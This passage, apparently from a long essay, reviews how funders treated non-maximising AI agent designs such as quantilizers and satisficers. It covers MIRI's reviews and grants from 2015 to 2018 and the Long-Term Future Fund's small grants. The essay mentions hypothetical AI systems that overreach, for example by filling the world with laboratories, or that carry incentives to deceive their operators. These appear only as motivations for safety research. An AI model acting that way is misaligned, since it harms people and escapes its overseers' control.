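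In a more practical version of the worry, an agent told to reach its goal as reliably as possible is maximising again, because it maximises the probability of success. Heitzig's remedy is to ask for a probability well below 100 per cent. The algorithm can handle this by counting a successful ending as 1 and any other ending as 0, with a target that might be 0.95. The remedy works only if the target is well inside the feasible range. In the shopping example, the only policy that meets a target of six apples is to walk and buy two packs, which is what a maximiser would do. If the best achievable chance of success is 96 per cent, a target of 95 per cent leaves almost as little freedom. An agent that could always succeed would have to fail on purpose one time in twenty to meet that target, unless the user accepts a range such as 95 to 100 per cent. Somebody has to choose a target that is neither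 too easy nor too hard, and for a difficult task this takes knowledge that the user may not have.

### Strength, and the fit with language models

Because developers compete, a safe design that accomplishes much less than its rivals may never be used. Heitzig answers that a non-maximising agent need not be weak. If the measure of success is flawed, the best policy will usually differ from the one that maximises it, so some restraint can improve real results.

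That is a good reply where the measure is poor, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A quantilizer can choose only plans that the trusted distribution contains. If the people it imitates have a one in a million chance of thinking of a cure for some disease, *q* must be around one in a million before the agent is likely to propose that cure, and the guarantee then permits a millionfold increase in expected harm. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of very capable AI as well as the risks.

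SatisfIA assumes that people write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. This rules out a single large neural network that learns both, which is the kind of network today's leading agents are built around. The proofs also require a correct model of a task with a limited number of situations. Dima and colleagues reply that learning could approximate the quantities the algorithm needs, and mention that this looked workable in preliminary experiments with a single quantity. Some of their safety measures would still need explicit probabilities for each action's outcomes, which the agent would have to learn separately.

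Quantilizers are closer to existing practice. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a way to approximate one with a base language model, which has been trained to predict human text but not trained further towards a goal. The simplest version draws ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the ten, so it is at most ten times as likely as it was in the base model. This guarantees that the expected harm is at most ten times the base model's. The method assumes that the base model's answers are safe, and it covers single answers better than long tasks, where harms can compound from step to step.

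Training a model to *be* a quantilizer is harder. An author at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Other researchers still have the model maximise but change what it learns from. *How to post-train on a surrogate* develops a method that gives unlikely outputs extra weight when choosing which ones to label. The method caps that weight because nobody can sample evenly from an exponentially large set of outputs. If methods like this work well, developers have less need for an agent that tolerates a bad measure.

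Language models may also have changed the problem. Thorstad told GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that such models don't pursue a badly specified goal literally. This is weak evidence, because it shows what a model writes in a chat and not what it does when training has rewarded a shortcut. But it puts some burden on proponents to show that the agents they fear resemble the agents people are building.

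### What a reviewer could fairly hold against a proposal

A reviewer who rejected a proposal because "any competent agent is a maximiser" would be assuming what the applicants dispute, and would be wrong about what the theorem shows. Armstrong's argument is a fair reason to reject a plain satisficer, but a reviewer who used it against a quantilizer or an aspiration-based agent would need to explain specifically how that design ends up building a maximiser.

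A quantilizer's safety comes from the trusted distribution, and an aspiration-based agent's safety comes from the choice of target and the safety measures. These are the main difficulties, and the proofs take them as given. A proposal that offered only more theorems about reaching targets would not address them, and a reviewer could cite Turner's result as a precise reason for that objection.

The most serious objection is probably that this work is far removed from trained language models. A competent reviewer could accept every proof and still expect the work to have no effect on the systems that companies deploy. The loss of capability is also a fair concern, although it applies to many other safety methods and matters less to a funder who wants options in case governments someday require safer designs.

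Fairly cheap experiments could settle some of these objections, none of which shows that the ideas are hopeless. Researchers could give a maximiser, a quantilizer and an aspiration-based agent the same task, with a harm known to the researchers but hidden from the agents, and report how much each agent achieves and how much harm it does. A reviewer could reasonably fund that test while refusing to fund a large programme of theory.

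## MIRI, 2015 to 2018: a funder's reviews and a programme its author left

Funders seldom publish what their reviewers thought of an unusual agenda. Open Philanthropy did so in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI for work it doubted. That summer MIRI launched a second agenda, which included research on agents that don't maximise, and within about a year the person leading that agenda had stopped working on it. This section covers the funder's decision and the researchers' own decision about the non-maximising work, which they already had money to pursue.

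### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI was founded in 2000, and in 2013 it turned to an agenda called Agent Foundations. Its researchers were trying to work out what good reasoning is in principle, so that people could one day build AI systems whose reasoning they understand. Open Philanthropy found the approach highly unusual and had trouble naming anyone clearly qualified to judge it, so it set up a review of five results from the previous 18 months. MIRI chose the results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by newer staff. This would show what an extra hire might contribute and avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

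Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that are settled but too hard to compute. One reviewer's example was the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Ordinary probability theory gives the claim that this digit is 7 a probability of 0 or 1, since the digit is fixed, but a sensible reasoner who can't compute it would say about 1/10. The other result concerned reflection, or how a program could check proofs about a new version of itself, given Gödel's theorem that powerful logical systems cannot prove their own consistency.

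Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these results as external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and at the end staff and advisers discussed it for a day.

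The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI in an email reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and how hard the results were, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning under such limits. Only the advisers were to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI, and they also had to say how much progress the results made on MIRI's own terms.

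This division matters for the question of groupthink because people with no stake in alignment research helped judge the mathematics, while a small circle within the field judged its relevance. As MIRI (2016) noted when announcing the grant, all four advisers had just co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda much closer to mainstream machine learning.

### The verdicts

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the three finished papers. Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave Beckstead his probability that outsiders would call each paper "good".

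| Paper | Outsiders on how hard it would be to match | Advisers on its promise for AI safety | Soares's forecast of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | About 20 people in the world have the background, and they would need less than a year | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" | 10% |
| Inductive coherence | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" | 20% |
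| Asymptotic convergence | A couple of weeks for an expert, according to one; a day or two for a competent graduate student, according to the other | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" | 8% |

The reflection paper got the best outside review, although Soares had given it only a 10 per cent chance of a good one. Its one outside reviewer called it an important milestone and wanted a follow-up project. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work as a whole was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In one summary of its advisers' impressions, it put all the reviewed output together at about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative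 AI within 20 years. That caveat has held up well, since the leading systems of 2026 are products of deep learning.

Many of the objections were specific and checkable by others, as quality filtering would predict. One outsider found gaps in the proof of the asymptotic convergence result and suspected they could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares had written beforehand that a charge of incorrectness would be quite surprising, but he then conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications.

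Another dispute was about what would count as progress. Inductive coherence is a property of methods that assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them. The paper's algorithm takes a claim *f* and a number *n*, and returns an estimate *M*(*n*, *f*) that converges to a final probability as *n* grows. One professor objected that the running time is doubly exponential in *n*, and that someone who has to stop early probably can't tell how far the estimate is from its final value. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal induction can't be computed at all, so what mattered to MIRI about the doubly exponential running time was mainly that the algorithm could be computed, which was an advance. Since the algorithm was impractical but wasn't meant to be practical, the remaining question is whether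 MIRI's aim was worth funding.

The advisers' objections on this point relied more on their own background. One expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and only occasionally by logic. Another thought that good research in this area would look like double Q-learning, a fix for a standard learning algorithm that overestimates how good its situation is. A third listed better ways to study reasoning with limited computing power, among them papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, who were both on the panel. (The reviewer admitted that the list was "very biased".)

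Soares agreed with a surprising amount of this, including that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But Soares argued that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work either, and that existing researchers would improve algorithms like Q-learning without MIRI's help. Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions: how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. Reading five papers could not settle either question, and Open Philanthropy itself called its judgement of relevance "particularly tentative".

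### Could any review have counted against MIRI?

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, explained why in an email that Soares reprints. He thought that techniques usable in a safe AI would have cores so simple that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around.

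This may be true, and simple ideas often look obvious afterwards. The argument also makes a reviewer's estimate of difficulty almost useless as evidence, because an easy result counts as a success and a hard one as honest exploration. A funder who accepted it would need some other way to tell MIRI from a group producing easy but unimportant results. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

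The choice of papers probably made MIRI look somewhat weaker than it was. Soares saw inductive coherence and asymptotic convergence as two halves of one result, neither compelling alone. The first method respects logical relations and the second learns statistical patterns in the outputs of long computations, but the simplest ways of doing these conflicted. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which most of the reviewers never saw. Soares had also listed another paper, which he thought had a better than 40 per cent chance of a "good" from outsiders, but it was not among the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

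### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

MIRI's full request came to $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy turned that down and gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, "despite our strong reservations". Besides its reservations about the quality of the research, it was concerned that MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from Taylor, little hands-on experience of machine learning. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

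Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because its own low assessment might be wrong. Qualified judges were hard to find, and MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did. If the assessment was wrong, the money could do a lot of good, especially as conventional funders were unlikely to step in. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might reflect deeper understanding, though familiarity can also make a judge lenient.

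Open Philanthropy also valued disagreement for its own sake. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and Open Philanthropy thought the field needed some people looking for ways those approaches could fail. It also intended the grant to thank MIRI for its early writing on the problem of giving AI the right values, and to compensate it for the time its staff had spent on the review. The investigators thought they could have justified any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would accurately signal their attitude.

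Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviews, published most of them and funded MIRI partly for the sake of intellectual diversity, which suggests it was not ruled by groupthink. But it also considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and particularly close to its own values, and years of conversation with MIRI had helped persuade it to fund work on AI risk in the first place. An unknown group with the same five results but no such history would probably have received the same reviews, but it is hard to see why it would have received the same grant.

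MIRI told its readers that the reviews were generally negative and that the criticisms were reasonable, or at least would take a longer conversation to resolve. It disputed one conclusion, that two of the papers were unlikely to lead anywhere. Those papers had led directly to logical induction, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that they had been steps in the right direction.

### The second and third grants

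Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. In October 2017 it renewed early, with $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the first grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. The first was that an unnamed machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation both in machine learning generally and with at least one close adviser. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's work. The second reason was that it had made more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.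 On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance" of turning out extremely valuable.

This is roughly how a funder should behave if it is looking for rare successes and doesn't insist that its panel agree. It also shows how much can depend on one reader. If that researcher had been busy, MIRI might have waited longer or received less for the same mathematics. Open Philanthropy gave the favourable opinion this much weight partly because people it already trusted thought highly of the researcher.

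For the next grant, in 2019, Open Philanthropy replaced the single programme officer with a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers, and set the amount by averaging their votes. MIRI (2019) announced $2,112,500 over two years. With the existing grant, that brought Open Philanthropy's support for that year to about $2.31 million. In November, Open Philanthropy increased the new grant to $2,652,500. Averaging reduces the influence of any one enthusiast or sceptic, but it helps less if the members got their opinions of MIRI from each other. In its brief write-up, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

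Three years after refusing MIRI $1.5 million a year, the funder was paying it considerably more than that, though it had never announced that its doubts about the research had gone away. The increase seems to have been due mostly to trust, a growing budget and one excellent review.

### The machine learning agenda

In July 2016, MIRI launched a second agenda, which was meant to be closer to the systems that companies were building, and promised to spend about half of its research time on it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight problems, such as getting a system to notice when its training data leave a case ambiguous, limiting its side effects, and removing its incentives to deceive its operators.

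The seventh problem was mild optimisation: how to design a system that pursues a goal "without trying too hard" and stops once it has done pretty well. MIRI's motivating example was a system that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its makers would be happy if it rented computers and searched through possible treatments, but unhappy if it filled the world with robotic laboratories that sped up the experiments and damaged the biosphere. MIRI distinguished mild optimisation, which restricts how much effort goes into a decision, from limits on impact, which restrict how much the decision changes the world. It called both under-explored.

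Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any in existence, and had in mind guarantees such as zero significant mistakes after a certain period. Taylor's own quantilizer doesn't meet that standard, because it rules out mistakes only if the trusted actions it draws on never lead to any.

Open Philanthropy counted this turn to machine learning in MIRI's favour, with some hesitation. It thought it might rate work under the new agenda more highly, but wasn't confident that MIRI would add much in an area where many others were competent. It did not review the agenda thoroughly, because there was hardly any work to review, so its verdict on MIRI did not cover mild optimisation. But it named impressive results from the new agenda as one possible reason to renew the grant after two years, which gave MIRI a financial reason to persist with it.

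### Why Taylor stopped

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) expected modest progress on the new agenda from five people: Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey. About a year after the launch, Taylor published a personal explanation, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for the agenda's title). Progress had been slow. Taylor had some concrete ideas on only one of the eight problems, the one about ambiguous data, and in retrospect they looked like a dead end.

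Taylor thought the main cause was that the problems were very hard, and blamed how they had been chosen. They had gone on the list because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. The typical argument for including one was that an existing method was flawed and that people somehow manage better. MIRI had made progress on its older problems, which had come with a stronger intuition that a solution existed. The new agenda was also meant to solve the whole alignment problem at once, so it had to include the parts that nobody understood.

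Another reason was Taylor's strong preference for theory over experiment. The new problems didn't suit pure theory because it was often unclear what would count as a solution. For instance, nobody had a mathematical statement of what it means for a system to pursue a goal in the outside world rather than just in its own sensory data. Taylor kept finding better things to think about, starting with logical induction around September 2016. Taylor was officially the lead but "mostly did other things" through April 2017, and conceded that this had made the official story somewhat misleading.

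The timing is awkward for Open Philanthropy because Taylor, the lead researcher, was already moving back to the kind of theory its reviewers had found unimpressive when MIRI announced the $500,000 grant in September 2016. MIRI's turn to machine learning had been one of the arguments for that grant. A year later, the theory won MIRI the larger grant, in the form of logical induction. In explaining the move, Taylor does not suggest that money caused it. Taylor had once thought that being understandable to outsiders, which can bring in money and prestige, was a significant advantage of the new agenda, but had since come to give this less weight.

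### Did the idea fail, or did its people leave?

A simpler explanation is that the programme lapsed because the staff changed. MIRI (2017) reported in July that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and four new full-time researchers had joined, and said that its shift in priorities reflected these changes. Three years later, in an online discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a commenter called Max wrote that MIRI had never done much work on the agenda "because the relevant key researchers left". Max called this third-hand information, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, adding that researchers there still looked at the problems periodically and mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

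Bensinger thus endorsed both explanations, which are reasonably compatible. Difficulty and taste better explain why so little happened before July 2017, when Taylor was still officially in charge, MIRI had just received the largest grant in its history, and the funder was hoping for results. The departures can't explain that period, but they help explain why nobody at MIRI picked the work up again. Newcomers could have done so, though they were unlikely to choose a programme whose lead author had publicly given it up.

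Loss of interest in the underlying scenario is a poor explanation. MIRI had designed the agenda for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends from existing machine learning. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that its senior staff had come to think short timelines more likely, which should have made the agenda more valuable to them. MIRI also had money, having just received its largest donation to date, $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

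One test for telling quality filtering from groupthink is whether an idea's own backers drop it while they could still continue, and this episode comes close to that test. On the agenda as a whole, the result favours the sceptics. People who believed in it and had every encouragement to continue found that they couldn't make progress, and they stopped without any gatekeeper forcing them to.

The evidence is much weaker for mild optimisation in particular. The official plan gave half of MIRI's time to eight problems, so an equal split would have given mild optimisation about 6 per cent, and the actual effort was probably smaller. Taylor reported a dead end on ambiguous data and deep conceptual confusion about goals in the outside world, but gave no separate verdict on mild optimisation. The complaint that nobody could say what a solution would look like also fits it less well, because work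 on quantilizers had already produced a precise definition and a theorem. Taylor still recommended the paper and suggested that people with a machine learning background start with several agendas, including this one, which suggests that Taylor did not think the idea had failed.

The researchers learned that a few theorists with other attractive problems to work on didn't find this set rewarding. A team that preferred experiments might have concluded otherwise, but MIRI had hardly anyone who could have run experiments. A funder considering a proposal on mild optimisation in 2018 could reasonably have asked how the applicants would avoid Taylor's difficulties, but MIRI's experience was not proof that the idea doesn't work.

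### What became of the research

Late in 2017, MIRI filed most of the agenda under a new heading, "robust delegation", according to its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). The heading covers cases in which someone hands a task to another agent and must be able to trust that agent. MIRI's main effort went into a new programme with much more engineering, a good deal of it unpublished. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, though it kept some research going. By then it was pessimistic about nearly all technical work in the field, so the change is not much evidence for or against mild optimisation.

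Work on quantilizers continued in separate projects by people in different places. Carey, one of the five people MIRI had expected to work on the agenda, wrote the 2019 analysis of when to use them, and Turner's later work on power-seeking also covered them. The approximation that uses a base language model needs none of the theory that Taylor found so hard to extend, and an experimenter could test it in an afternoon.

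## The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants for unusual people, 2017 to 2026

After MIRI's researchers moved on from their machine learning agenda, most of the people still thinking about mild optimisation worked alone or nearly so. Such people mainly need a few months' salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants of that kind from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of roughly $42,000. Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal grant to MIRI was nearly ninety times that average.

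### How the managers decided

The LTFF's managers worked part-time. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund meant to rely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as technical research, policy or running organisations.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) gives the clearest account of the early procedure. The managers took applications for about a month, then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks. They chose grants through independent voting and discussion. The manager who most favoured a grant usually wrote the explanation. The fund's host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then checked that each grant was legal and practical. The managers recommended $923,150, but the fund's *April 2019* page (2019) lists $875,150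 for 21 grantees.

Independent votes help keep one manager's mistake from spreading to the others, though discussion can undo some of that. The manager most in favour of a grant writes the public explanation, so readers see the case against it only as that manager chose to present it.

The fund replaced its grant rounds with rolling applications in 2021, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021*. By the end of that year, its reports named the manager who had evaluated each grant. The managers judged proposals against a common standard, "the bar", and tried to raise enough money to fund every proposal above it.

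| Period | Grantees or grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 21 | $875,150 | $42,000 |
| July 2021 report | 18 | $982,469 | $55,000 |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 |

In the last of these periods, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the fund accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications and 50.0 per cent of those that passed an initial screening. These figures imply that the managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. One manager, who did not handle these "desk rejections", said they were mostly proposals with little connection to the long-term future, such as animal shelters or criminal justice reform. The manager knew of no formal policy for them.

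The fund accepted half of the serious applications, which suggests it wasn't generally hostile to unfamiliar people. But the figure covers degrees, conferences and biosecurity as well as alignment research, so it doesn't show how unusual alignment agendas fared. It also leaves out people who never applied. In a comment on the fund's December 2021 report, one reader mentioned dozens of people who were wary of applying because they knew too little about what the fund wanted. Parikh was puzzled, since the form took less than an hour, but another reader knew a successful applicant who had probably spent more than thirty hours on it.

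### A grant for mild optimisation

The LTFF did fund work on mild optimisation in its April 2019 round, when it backed Alex Turner, then a third-year doctoral student in computer science living on a teaching assistantship. The project's title referred to a thesis on "mild optimization and corrigibility" (corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). Turner wanted time to think deeply about these two parts of MIRI's machine learning agenda, which Jessica Taylor had publicly stopped working on by then.

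Turner had already designed Attainable Utility Preservation, a way of measuring an agent's impact. It penalises the agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The hope was that a paperclip maximiser with this penalty would make a few thousand paperclips and leave the rest of the world alone.

The manager who recommended the grant thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and said that various other researchers agreed. The manager liked how Turner worked, but asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction. Some researchers whose judgement the manager trusted were excited about impact measures, and without their support the manager would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

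The fund manager supported Turner's work on impact measures, a subject that proponents call neglected, despite expecting the research to fail. If groupthink had been as strong as the fund's harshest critics suppose, the application should have been rejected. But Turner's success depended on having admirers whom the manager already trusted. The manager admitted to lacking the time to form a reliable view of impact measures and to mostly deferring to others. With an equally able student who lacked such admirers, the manager would have had nobody to defer to.

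Turner's later theorems on power-seeking became some of the better arguments against satisficers and some quantilizers. Whether or not the LTFF paid for any of that work, its grant went to a researcher who turned out to be willing to criticize these designs.

One grant shows that studying satisficers or quantilizers didn't in itself disqualify an applicant. The fund's reports describe only the grants it made, so they don't show how many other people applied for money to study these subjects or what happened to their applications. The record of grants is also incomplete, because 52 of the 327 grants made from January 2022 to April 2023 went to people who asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

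### Odd ideas and familiar people

Three other grants in the April 2019 round went to people doing "deconfusion", which means making vague concepts clear enough to reason about. All three proposals differed greatly from ordinary machine learning.

Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to learn about safe exploration from ecosystems. A mutation that helps one organism changes the conditions for all the others, which could in principle make the whole ecosystem collapse. This seldom happens, so evolution may have produced mechanisms that allow new traits to arise without destroying what already exists. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system cannot represent. AlphaGo, for example, can only represent positions on a Go board, so it cannot form plans to take over the world. David Girardo planned to use tools from category theory, differential geometry and neuroscience to describe how minds build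 abstractions.

The manager who recommended the three grants gave similar reasons for each. The research directions seemed promising, and the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with the applicant. The report discloses that Srinivasan had also co-founded a software company with the manager. MIRI's researchers were to judge the quality of the work for all three grants.

These explanations include little about why the research should succeed, so an outsider can't check the assessment. A stranger also couldn't have offered years of good conversation as evidence. The LTFF's managers treated MIRI as the natural referee, though three years earlier Open Philanthropy had considered MIRI so unusual that it struggled to find anyone qualified to review it. The same odd idea could therefore look heterodox to one funder and respectable to the other.

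Applicants didn't always need to know a manager personally. In the same round, a manager recommended paying for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific thinking, as prizes at two mathematical olympiads. The manager did not know the applicant, had no strong endorsement of the team, and called this the weakest part of the case. But the community already loved the idea. In this small sample, it helped a great deal if the managers knew either the person or the idea.

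*December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes some larger grants to support people from other fields. The fund gave $305,000 for the first PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme that paired people from fields such as evolutionary biology with alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, was persuaded mainly by the quality of the mentors. Hubinger worried that fellows with little background in AI safety would leave the field afterwards, but thought the grant worth making partly to find out whether they would. The fellows brought knowledge from their own fields, but the alignment researchers who mentored them chose the projects.

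Another $250,000 paid for an engineer to work with Philip Thomas, a professor who studied "Seldonian" algorithms, which let a user name an unwanted behaviour and cap the probability that the trained system shows it. Hubinger wasn't especially excited about the existing algorithms but thought the framework focused on real safety concerns. The main objection was practical, since Thomas had very little experience hiring or managing engineers. This was one of the round's largest grants, and because it went to an academic with a separate framework, it is probably the best evidence in these two reports that the fund could assess an unfamiliar approach on its merits.

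The managers' trust in one researcher could also help another person get funded. The fund had supported John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, several times. When Aysajan Eziz applied to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, Oliver Habryka had little information about Eziz but recommended $45,000 because having more people work with Wentworth seemed likely to be worthwhile. Someone who wanted to learn from a researcher unknown to the managers would have had a harder time.

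### Near the bar

The fund fictionalised the cases in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, but some of the grants in its reports were close calls too. In April 2019, the grant that one manager felt least sure about went to someone who wanted to study current AI techniques before starting a doctorate. The manager had heard good things about the applicant but hadn't had time to look into them. The manager accepted a lighter check because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

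In late 2021 the fund gave David Reber, a doctoral student, $20,000 to free up time for reading about AI safety. It declined to buy Reber out of teaching altogether, partly because the managers were unsure about the research. It also gave $14,125 to someone known publicly only as Gurkenglas, who planned to study neural networks by finding which different inputs produce the same activation in a neuron. Adam Gleave found the idea "somewhat speculative" but interesting enough to try for three months, with a renewal if the results looked promising.

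When the managers had doubts about a project, they sometimes funded a smaller part of it. This suits unusual research with a cheap first step, such as comparing a quantilizer with a maximiser on a simple task, which could be done in three months. It is less suited to work that needs several years of theory.

### Can weak research harm a field?

The managers sometimes worried that a bad grant could do more harm than wasting its own cost, which gave them reason to be less relaxed about failure, even in a fund looking for rare successes. The one who recommended Turner worried that, without good judges behind it, such a grant might draw attention away from better approaches and dilute the field with dubious philosophical assumptions. With other grants, one manager feared that beginners on an ordinary academic path would drift into making AI more capable, which the manager generally thought harmful.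 Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund in 2021, suspected that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who pretended to care about the cause.

EA Funds argues the opposite in launching the LTFF's successor. It expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify all the rest, so it wants funding that tolerates failure. A Manifund commenter had made a similar argument about start-ups to an LTFF grantmaker.

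The disagreement depends on how much harm the average failure does. Suppose one grant in a hundred produces work worth 1,000 times its cost, and the other 99 produce nothing useful. If each grant costs one unit, funding all hundred costs 100 units and produces work worth 1,000, a net gain of 900. The policy is worthwhile unless the average failure does harm worth more than about nine times its own cost (900 divided by 99). If the success were worth only 150 times its cost, average harm of about half the cost of a failed grant would cancel the gain.

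Nobody has measured these harms. The worry about attention applies least to neglected work, because an agenda that few people read can't distract many people. A fashionable agenda with weak foundations could waste far more of the field's time, as Dan Hendrycks thinks mechanistic interpretability has done. The worry about dubious assumptions is more troubling for heterodox research, because a reviewer who rejects its assumptions can count them both as a reason to expect failure and as a danger to everyone else.

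Still, the worry has some basis, because new researchers often learn what alignment is from whatever is available, and a small field has few experienced people to correct them. In Turner's case, the manager asked whether good judges disagreed with the manager's own pessimism. That seems a reasonable solution, as long as the judges don't all come from the same circle.

### More money and shorter explanations

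At the end of 2021 the LTFF received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bergal expected the fund to rely mainly on large funders from then on, since donations from small funders would no longer be enough.

This made the LTFF a less independent alternative to those funders, though its managers still chose its grants. Bergal, who worked for Open Philanthropy at the time, warned readers not to treat the LTFF's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do. Another manager thought that the main funders in this area did not have wildly different bars, especially for small grants. An applicant rejected by one funder could still apply to another, but the second opinion might not be very different.

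Bergal and colleagues also announced that most grants would now get a one-sentence summary. When a reader asked why the December 2021 report had taken more than eight months to appear, Parikh replied that writing reports took time away from making grants, and that good part-time managers were hard to find and tended to leave for other projects. Parikh added that having so much Open Philanthropy money reduced the need for transparency. That is fair to small donors, who no longer provided most of the money. But it became harder to tell quality filtering from groupthink, because the fund explained its decisions in less detail as it made more of them.

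### Why the fund closed

By 2026 money had become less of a problem. Other organisations were making many small grants, and Parikh was hearing from funders who wanted to give away billions of dollars earned by employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the field lacked the ability to notice and act on important things that others had underrated, more than it lacked the time to read applications.

Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop this ability, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work and rarely have deep knowledge of any area unless they bring years of experience. That makes it hard for them to feel sure enough of an overlooked or "low status" idea to back it. Their past commitments and constant need to ask others for information also make it hard to change direction quickly.

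This is a serious concession from someone who had led one of the field's main sources of small grants. Someone who can't judge a proposal in depth has to fall back on references, reputation and the opinion of colleagues, and these favour ideas that already have friends. A fund staffed by honest people who dislike conformity could still end up with conventional choices. (The LTFF had part-time managers partly to avoid this, and the manager in Turner's case was short of detailed knowledge all the same.)

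Parikh and the other managers also had other things to do, which they thought would achieve more. Parikh was tired of CEA's legal and reputational worries, which had narrowed what the fund considered. These worries arose over grants to individuals or for-profit companies, for example, or for work close to policy advocacy, and many such grants took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh called CEA's caution a reasonable trade-off but didn't want to make it.

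A theoretical project on non-maximising agents seems unlikely to endanger CEA's reputation. But a volunteer group not attached to a legal entity, or a researcher who wanted to be paid directly, might have run into the administrative problem.

The managers chose not to hand the LTFF's name to new people, because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular individuals. They divided the remaining money between two successors. About $0.9 million went to a new fund at EA Funds, and the managers kept control of about $2.8 million, mainly to spend through Lightcone Commons and on people who had already applied to the LTFF.

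### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds set up the Transformative AI Fund to continue the LTFF's work with early, small and speculative projects. Most grants should be below $150,000. EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, since larger institutions already serve established organisations well. Anyone can apply at any time.

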